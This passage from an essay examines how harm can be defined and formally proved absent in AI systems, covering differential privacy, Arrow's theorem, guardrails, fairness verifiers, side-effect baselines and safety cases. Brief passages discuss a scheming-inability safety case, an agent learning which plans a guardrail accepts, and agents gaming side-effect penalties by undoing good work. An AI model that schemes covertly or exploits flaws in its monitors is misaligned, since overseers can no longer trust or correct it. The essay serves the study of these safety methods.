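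Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, is between agreement and conflict. It limits how much one person's data can affect what a system publishes. Let $M$ be the system, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two databases that differ only in one person's record. A common version requires, for every set of possible outputs $T$,

$$\Pr(M(D)\in T)\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr(M(D')\in T)+\delta.$$

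Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give more privacy. The original version sets $\delta$ to zero.

Researchers have since proposed many variants and proved theorems for converting between most of them. For example, Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke proved that a guarantee of $\rho$ under their "zero-concentrated" variant implies the version above with $\varepsilon=\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\ln(1/\delta)}$. If $\rho=0.1$ and $\delta$ is one in a million, $\varepsilon$ is about 2.45.

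Some conversions work in only one direction. A system that publishes the whole database with probability one in a million, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the version above with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$, but it violates the original version at every value of $\varepsilon$.

Conversions are possible because all these variants measure how much the output would change if one person's data changed. The agreement depends on leaving out other privacy concerns. In an example from Dwork and Aaron Roth, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer then raises a smoker's premiums. The study has made the smoker worse off, but differential privacy does not count this as a breach because the findings would have been almost the same without the smoker's data. In effect, privacy researchers agreed on a baseline, which people who define harm have not done.

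Voting is more like fairness. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a single ranking for society. It sets the following conditions for these rules.

- The rule must produce a complete and consistent ranking whatever people's preferences are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, society must rank it higher.
- Society's ranking of two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two.
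- No single person's preferences may always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all these conditions. Majority voting, for example, can rank options in a circle. If one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then most voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The circular ranking of tuberculosis treatments is the same paradox with patients in place of voters, because the rule ranks one treatment above another when it is better for more patients. Many economists conclude from Arrow's theorem that a rule needs information about how much each person gains or loses, and using that information also removed the circularity in the treatment ranking.

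With only two options, majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions, so whether definitions agree depends on the exact question as well as the concept. In these cases, definitions agreed when people were trying to capture one thing and accepted the same examples of it. They conflicted when a single decision had to satisfy several requirements, often on behalf of people with different interests. This suggests where to expect conflict over harm, though a few famous cases cannot establish a general law.

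Once people agree on a baseline, definitions of harm are somewhat like variants of differential privacy. For example, a drop in the survival rate sets a minimum for counterfactual harm. Disagreements about the baseline, or about how much harm to one person can be justified by a benefit to another, are more like voting.

### Combining different kinds of harm

Harm also has dimensions that are difficult to combine. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) study this problem for concepts such as democracy, which depends on voter turnout and civil liberties. They treat each dimension as a voter with its own ranking of the options, so they can use the mathematics of voting.

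Dimensions may have different kinds of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order, such as mild, moderate and severe. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, also makes differences meaningful. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so one thing can be twice as long as another. Anna Khmelnitskaya proved that, under conditions similar to Arrow's, a ranking that combines groups of dimensions with separate scales must depend on one group alone.

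Suppose a treatment can shorten patients' lives and cause them distress. We can measure years of life on a ratio scale, but suppose we can only put levels of distress in order. One of Khmelnitskaya's conditions requires that the ranking not change if we multiply all the years by the same number, or change the distress scores in any way that keeps their order.

Suppose that losing two years of life with less distress is worse than losing one year with more distress. The condition then implies that doubling the loss of life is always worse, however much distress it avoids, even when the choice is between losing 20 seconds and losing ten.

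A smaller increase leads to the same result. If losing 10% more life to reduce distress were ever worthwhile, the condition would make it worthwhile every time. Eight such trades in a row would then count as an improvement even though they multiplied the loss of life by 2.14, which contradicts the original judgement. Leaving ties aside, length of life must therefore always take priority. If the original judgement had gone the other way, distress would always take priority.

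Neither result is a sensible way to measure harm. Hedden and Nebel trace the problem to the condition about multiplying the years. Converting years to months changes the numbers but not the losses, so it should not affect the ranking. But replacing losses of two years and one year with losses of 20 seconds and ten seconds changes what happens to the patients. Khmelnitskaya's framework records only numbers, so it treats both changes the same way. If the condition applies only to changes of units, many ways of combining the dimensions become possible.

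This is a convincing reply, though Hedden and Nebel acknowledge that someone could defend the stricter condition on other grounds. The reply removes one mathematical objection to an overall measure of harm but does not establish which measure to use. Hedden and Nebel doubt that one method suits every concept, and think there may be no fact about which method is correct for some concepts.

They also consider ranking one option above another only when it is at least as good on every dimension. This rule cannot compare many pairs, such as a treatment that shortens life and one that causes more distress, so they prefer complete rankings. But a rule against harm may not need a complete ranking. If a treatment neither shortens anyone's life nor adds to their distress, a doctor can call it harmless on both dimensions without deciding how to weigh one against the other.

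### What an impossibility theorem about harm would need

An impossibility theorem about defining harm would first need an exact description of what a definition does. For example, a definition might take a causal model, an act and each person's utilities, and classify the act as harmful or harmless for each person. The theorem would then need formal conditions that people agree any acceptable definition must meet, and a proof that no definition meets them all. Ideally, dropping any one condition would remove the conflict, so that readers could see what they would have to give up.

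The earlier examples of the golf clubs and the lottery ticket are enough for a small theorem of this kind. Consider three conditions.

1. Whether an event harms someone depends only on how well off they were before, are now, and would otherwise have been.
2. Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs.
3. Ann harms Bob by stopping him from buying the winning ticket.

Suppose the clubs and the ticket would have raised well-being by the same amount from the same starting level. The first condition then requires the same answer in both cases, but the other two require different answers. So no definition can meet all three conditions, although a definition can meet any two.

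This proof is easy, but it isn't very persuasive because people disagree about its conditions. Hanna rejects the second and Unruh rejects the third. Someone who thinks interfering with a person is different from withholding a gift would reject the first. Arrow's theorem is much more troubling because each of its conditions seems modest. Bradley's desiderata are too imprecise to replace the conditions in the proof about harm. Unruh also argues that the hybrid account can classify all harms correctly and still be unified.

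The closest published result may be a proposition that Koch and colleagues adapt from earlier research on regret. It concerns rules that compare two options at a time and depend on what would have happened under the other option. Koch and colleagues prove that such a rule avoids circular rankings in every possible case only if the value of getting outcome $y$ when the other option would have given $y'$ has the form

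$$u(y)+h(y,y'), \quad \text{where } h(y,y')=h(y',y).$$

The second term is the same whichever option a person chooses, so it cancels out. The person then chooses as if only the utility $u$ of what actually happens mattered. A rule of this kind therefore cannot both avoid circles in every case and let what would have happened affect the choice.

This is a real impossibility result, but it concerns rules for making choices, not definitions of harm. It also assumes that the rule treats the two options alike. Measuring harm against a fixed default gives one option a special role, so the proposition does not apply.

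Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims a broader impossibility, that no specification can contain all the information about harm if the truth about harm is external to it. The proof is circular because it assumes that a specification cannot fully capture something external to it. A note about how a coin landed can contain all the information about the result, even though the coin is external to the note. Young may still be right that real specifications of harm are always incomplete, but that would not show that the definitions of harm conflict.

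Other impossibility results assume a definition of harm. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, prove a tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness when an AI system gives public advice that both attackers and defenders can use. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2021 proof that no general procedure can determine whether an action by a sufficiently powerful system will cause harm. Beckers and colleagues prove that their own definition can require too much computation to apply when there are many variables, although they do not expect this to be a major obstacle in practice.

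*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than 40 proven or proposed limits, including Arrow's theorem, the fairness theorems and theorems about population ethics. None of them concerns rival definitions of harm. No one appears to have proved since then that a widely accepted set of conditions on the definition of harm is impossible to meet. Such a proof could exist without being well known, because relevant work is spread across philosophy, statistics, economics and computer science.

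## What would a proof that an AI system does no harm have to assume?

Anyone who wants to prove that an AI system does no harm must first define harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions", and adds that current methods could not give strong assurances about the most advanced systems. AI systems have since become much better at writing proofs, but somebody still has to choose the assumptions.

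### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) outlines a proof with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it fails.

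Let $\pi$ be the system's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and let $m$ be the world model. The specification is a function $\psi(\pi,m)$ with a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the policy harms somebody. The verifier calculates or estimates that value, and the system passes if the value is in a permitted range. Every choice about harm, including the choice of baseline, is part of $\psi$.

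The proof applies to a model of the world, which may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a policy that is provably safe for $n$ steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With an error rate of 0.1% and 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability of safety is only about 37%.

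They also acknowledge that "harm" is vague and has controversial edge cases. A specification could avoid this problem by requiring that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would have to find out what the chatbot believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* proves that nobody can infer a system's beliefs from its behaviour alone, even if the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in familiar settings.

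In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues offer the actual-causation definition of harm as a starting point. For brevity, they say that an act caused an outcome if the outcome would have been different without the act. The full definition also allows some facts to be held fixed. Without that allowance, it would not rank treatment 2 as more harmful than treatment 1 in the earlier two-treatment example, and neither would a program that implemented the appendix literally.

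### Proofs that a classifier is fair

Some programs can already check whether another program meets a formal definition of fairness. FairSquare, which Aws Albarghouthi and colleagues presented in 2017, takes a decision-making program, a model of the population and a fairness condition, such as a minimum ratio between two groups' hiring rates. It tries to prove that the program meets the condition or that it does not. VeriFair, by Osbert Bastani, Xin Zhang and Armando Solar-Lezama (2019), samples random people from the population model until it has enough evidence to decide whether the condition holds. This works for larger machine learning models than FairSquare can handle, but leaves a small chance of a wrong answer.

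A certificate from such a tool covers only the criterion the user chose. In the earlier two-group example, the tool with equal error rates would pass a test of equalized odds but fail a test of equal precision. The certificate also depends on the population model. Suppose an employer rejects everyone with three or more past arrests, and the model assumes that 20% of each group has that many. The proof of demographic parity would be correct, but if the true figure for one group were 30%, the employer would still violate demographic parity.

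Some newer tools don't need a population model. Fairify, which Sumon Biswas and Hridesh Rajan presented in 2023, checks whether a neural network could treat two people differently when they differ only in a protected trait, such as race. This condition concerns only the network's inputs and outputs, so the check can cover every possible input. But a network that ignored race and rejected people by zip code would pass.

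Some safety rules are also about outputs alone. A proof that a medical system never recommends two particular drugs together requires no model of the patient. A proof that its recommendations harm nobody does require a model of the patient, because harm depends on what happens after the recommendation.

### What "harm at most 10%" permits

Suppose a hospital requires proof that a treatment's harm is at most 10%. The table applies this limit to the two-treatment example, using four combinations of definition and baseline. Bold marks the options that pass.

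| Definition and baseline | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Counterfactual, compared with no treatment | **0%** | **0%** | **10%** |
| Counterfactual, compared with treatment 1 | 30% | **0%** | 16% |
| Actual-causation, compared with a cure | 46% | 16% | 20% |
| Interventionist, compared with treatment 1 | 30 points | **0** | **0** |

Treatment 2 passes on two rows and fails on two, although every row describes the same patients. A company selling treatment 2 and a critic of it could therefore publish valid proofs of opposite conclusions about whether its harm is within the limit. On the third row nothing passes, so a system that had to obey that specification would be forbidden every option, including leaving the patient alone.

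The 10% figure for treatment 2 also depends on the earlier assumption that allergy and robustness are independent. The company could prove a limit of 20%, but not 10%, from survival rates alone.

### Limits on the probability of a harmful event

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues leave the definition of harm open. They represent harm as an event $H$ that either happens or does not, and ask how a guardrail, a program that blocks dangerous actions, could limit the probability of $H$ when the true theory of the world is unknown.

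Their answer resembles consulting a committee whose members each hold a different theory. If one member is right but nobody knows which, the safe course is to listen to whoever predicts the most harm. Since some theories fit the data very badly, the guardrail considers only those that are still plausible. It ranks the theories by their probability given the data, and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the probability that the true theory had before any data arrived, then with a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

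$$\Pr(H\mid \text{true theory})\le \max_{\text{plausible theories}}\Pr(H\mid \text{theory})$$

for every action at every time.

Suppose the true theory had an initial probability of 1% and the designers want 95% confidence. Then $\alpha$ must be below 0.0005. Suppose also that the risk of an action is one in 1,000 under a theory with a probability of 99.9%, and 60% under the only other theory. The average risk is about 0.16%, but the guardrail has to use 60%, so it would probably block the action.

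Bengio and colleagues tested this on a simulated gambling machine with ten options that explodes if a payout is too high. With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail blocked almost everything. With $\alpha$ near 1, explosions were frequent. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per turn, because a 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% risk of an explosion overall. A theorem about harm therefore needs a limit defined for either one action or everything the system does.

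They describe their method as compatible with the definitions of both Richens et al. and Beckers et al., as long as harm is a yes-or-no event. The inequality is compatible with both, but the choice of event affects how much data can help. If $H$ is "the patient dies", a large trial of treatment 2 will bring the estimated risk close to 20%. If $H$ is "the patient dies but would have lived without treatment", no trial can distinguish a theory in which this happens to nobody from one in which it happens to 20% of patients. Unless the designers initially considered the second theory almost impossible, the guardrail's estimate will stay at 20% or above, however many patients the trial includes.

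The successor to this work, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, also lets designers choose the event and describe it in ordinary language. If its guardrail lets a prediction double the odds of that event compared with giving no prediction, the risk can rise much more in situations that are already dangerous. A risk of one in 1,000 can rise to about two in 1,000, while a risk of 50% can rise to 67%.

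The paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that raises the odds of the event beyond a set limit, even with the guardrail in place. The proof assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among the possible ones and that training does not favour them. It does not cover deliberate misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It measures risk by what someone could reasonably conclude from the available data, which may leave out undiscovered hazards.

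Bengio and his colleagues concede that choosing an event that could withstand optimization would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They think an imperfect choice is good enough because only the guardrail uses it, and training never rewards the predictor for avoiding the event. This is a good reason not to expect the predictor to exploit flaws in the definition, but a separate agent that proposes plans could still do so by learning which ones the guardrail accepts. The 2024 paper lists that problem among its open questions.

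### What a computer can check

Even if people agreed on a definition of harm, a computer might not be able to apply it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a language model that can produce any finite text and a guard that must block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one. It proves that such a guard exists only if an algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. For some precisely defined policies, no such algorithm exists, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The theorem does not show how often a real guard would make mistakes.

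A program can in principle check whether an act harmed somebody under the actual-causation definition, but the check can be slow. The program must find an alternative act and a set of facts to hold fixed that together lead to a better outcome. It must also rule out that a smaller part of the act would have been enough. Beckers and colleagues prove that this problem is DP-complete. The first task is in NP, where a "yes" is easy to check but may be hard to find, and the second is in co-NP, where a "no" is easy to check. DP-complete problems combine the two kinds and are at least as hard as any problem in either class. The time they take probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. If a program can hold each of 100 facts fixed or not, there are about $10^{30}$ combinations.

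Measuring the amount of harm takes several such searches. A program can test whether the harm is at least some value, then halve the range of possible values after each test. With 1,000 possible values, it needs about ten tests, but each result may be hard to compute.

Beckers and colleagues expect these worst cases to be uncommon, because many practical models have few variables or a lot of symmetry. They add that checking is much easier if an act counts as a cause only when the outcome would have been different without it. But the appendix on guaranteed safe AI uses this short version of causation, and it assigns the same harm to both treatments. A designer who adopted it to save time would be proving a different claim. These results also concern a single act in known circumstances, whereas a proof about an AI system has to cover all the circumstances in its world model.

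### Baselines for side effects

AI safety researchers were already arguing about baselines in 2018. They wanted to stop agents from causing damage that nobody had thought to prohibit, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. One idea was to penalize an agent for changing the world, which requires a baseline to compare the result against. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues compared three possible baselines.

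- **Starting state:** The agent pays a penalty for any difference from how things were when it began. This gives it a reason to prevent changes that other people make. In one example, it takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it.
- **Inaction:** The agent pays for any difference from how things would be if it had never acted. This can give it a reason to undo its own good work. An agent that gets a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt can collect the reward and then put the vase back, since the vase would have broken without the agent.
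- **Stepwise inaction:** The agent compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once it has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so putting it back incurs a penalty. However, the agent pays nothing for damage that doing nothing would also cause. On a winding road, a car that does nothing will crash, so the agent driving it pays no penalty for spilling the passenger's coffee.

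The paper suggests "following the road" as a better default for the car, but notes that such defaults are hard to define without referring to a particular task. Richens and colleagues have the same difficulty with their default action, which depends on what a doctor or a passer-by ought to do.

Alexander Turner and colleagues used the stepwise baseline in attainable utility preservation, a method that penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals. Later work by Krakovna and others showed that an agent should sometimes undo its effects. Suppose an agent goes out and leaves the door open, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent goes back and closes the door. With the stepwise baseline, the agent has already received the penalty for opening the door and gains nothing by closing it.

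### "Harm" in safety cases and law

Companies already make formal-looking claims about harm in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In April 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reported that the safety case never defined "severe harm".

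Elsewhere, the company had described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left it to society to decide which incidents qualify. The six reviewers answered that, until society agrees, the company must state the scale of harm it has in mind. They needed a definition to complete the review, so they defined severe harm as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

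The threshold affects whether the company's argument succeeds. One premise is that an AI system could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans. The reviewers give two counterexamples in which ordinary mistakes got past ordinary controls. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike failure is a strong counterexample, but Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold for financial losses.

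Safety cases that use precise probabilities still need a shared definition of harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example safety case for a company called RobotCorp. The example limits the probability of harm without human malice to one in 20,000, allowing one in 40,000 for scheming and the same for mistakes. A separate safety case has to cover the mistakes. If the scheming case counted any loss above $1 billion and the other counted only deaths, neither would count a mistake that caused a loss above $1 billion but killed nobody.

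The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. Beckers and colleagues counted more than 29 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal for the Act, and noted that stakeholders had asked for a definition. The Act adopted in 2024 defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but does not define harm. It does list the consequences that make an incident "serious", such as death, serious damage to health or property, and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A regulator can recognize these without calculating anybody's utility. But the AI system must have "directly or indirectly" led to them, so the regulator still needs a view about causation.

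### A theorem about helpfulness and harmlessness

In October 2026, Mattsson and colleagues proved that, under a formal definition, an AI system cannot always be both helpful and harmless. In their model, a defender and an attacker play a game once, and whatever one gains the other loses. An AI system advises both and cannot tell them apart. Three conditions conflict in this setting.

1. The advice always lets the defender work out the best strategy.
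2. In at least one game, the advice does not let the attacker work out the best strategy.
3. Both players receive the same advice and can interpret it equally well.

For example, suppose a defender can guard one of two sites, and a successful attack costs 3 units at the northern site and 1 at the southern. The AI system advises guarding the north three-quarters of the time, which makes the average loss 0.75 whichever site is attacked. An attacker who reads this advice can solve one equation to find their own best strategy, which is to attack the north a quarter of the time. An attacker could easily solve a game this small without the advice. In large games, finding the best strategy without it is much harder, but the defender's strategy reveals which options matter, so the attacker only has to solve a set of linear equations.

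The theorem assumes that the attacker can compute at least as much as the defender and that the defender has no secret key for decoding the advice. Mattsson and colleagues chose games with directly opposed interests because helpfulness and harmfulness are easy to define there, but they acknowledge that most real interactions are different. A developer can also avoid the conflict by screening users, asking them questions that attackers would struggle to answer, or giving imperfect advice. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system raises the defender's average payoff from 0.5 to 0.75 by revealing information only when it is useless to the attacker.

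Another of their examples shows how important the choice of baseline is. A defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker does not know which. Without an AI system, the attacker makes a minor attack and the defender gets a payoff of 2. Now suppose an AI system knows the defender's type and can prove it publicly. If the defender is strong, the system reveals this, the attacker stays away, and the defender gets 3. If the system reveals nothing, the attacker infers that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, and the defender gets −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

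The AI system's choices never leave the defender worse off than staying silent at that moment would. Revealing strength prevents a major attack, and a weak defender would face one whatever the system did. But the defender is 5.5 units worse off on average than in a world without the system. A proof based on stepwise inaction could still certify this system as harmless to the person it was meant to protect.

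### How to state a no-harm theorem

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* is a good model for stating such a result. In its opening example, doctors choose between surgery and medication for four patients at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but an average harm rate of one-half. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and halves the harm rate. The paper states which action it uses for comparison and how much weight it gives to harm. It also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and identifies the one quantity that cannot be estimated from data, the correlation between a patient's outcomes under the two actions. A reader who disagrees with the conclusion can therefore see which choice or assumption to dispute.

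A theorem about treatment 2 could be equally explicit.

| Choice | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|
| Utility | 1 for survival, 0 for death |
| Baseline | No treatment |
| Causation | The patient would have lived under the baseline |
| Harm weight | None, because the limit applies to harm alone and benefits cannot offset it |
| Aggregation | Average over all patients, with one treatment each |
| Untestable assumption | Allergy is independent of survival without treatment |
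| Conclusion | Expected harm is 10% |

A limit on the average could still allow an unfair distribution, so the theorem may also need a limit for each protected group. If all the allergic patients belonged to one minority that made up a fifth of the population, the treatment would harm half of that minority and nobody else.

Designers who cannot agree on a definition can prove a result under several. In the earlier table, the harm from treatment 1 is at most 16% on every row, while the harm from treatment 2 reaches 20%. Sometimes one proof covers two definitions. Counterfactual harm is always at least as large as any drop in the survival rate, so a limit on counterfactual harm also limits interventionist harm measured against the same baseline, but not the reverse. When no option satisfies every definition, as with the 10% limit, the designers at least learn which definition each option violates.

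It may be easier to prove a limit on the bad outcome itself. In the two-treatment example, every definition counts a loss only when patients die, so a proof that at most 20% of patients die limits harm to 20% under every definition, whatever the baseline. Such a proof still needs a model of how patients respond, but not of what would have happened to them otherwise. However, deaths that nobody could have prevented also count against the treatment. No system could pass this test in a hospice, where nearly all the patients are dying, so the system's designers would again have to choose a baseline.
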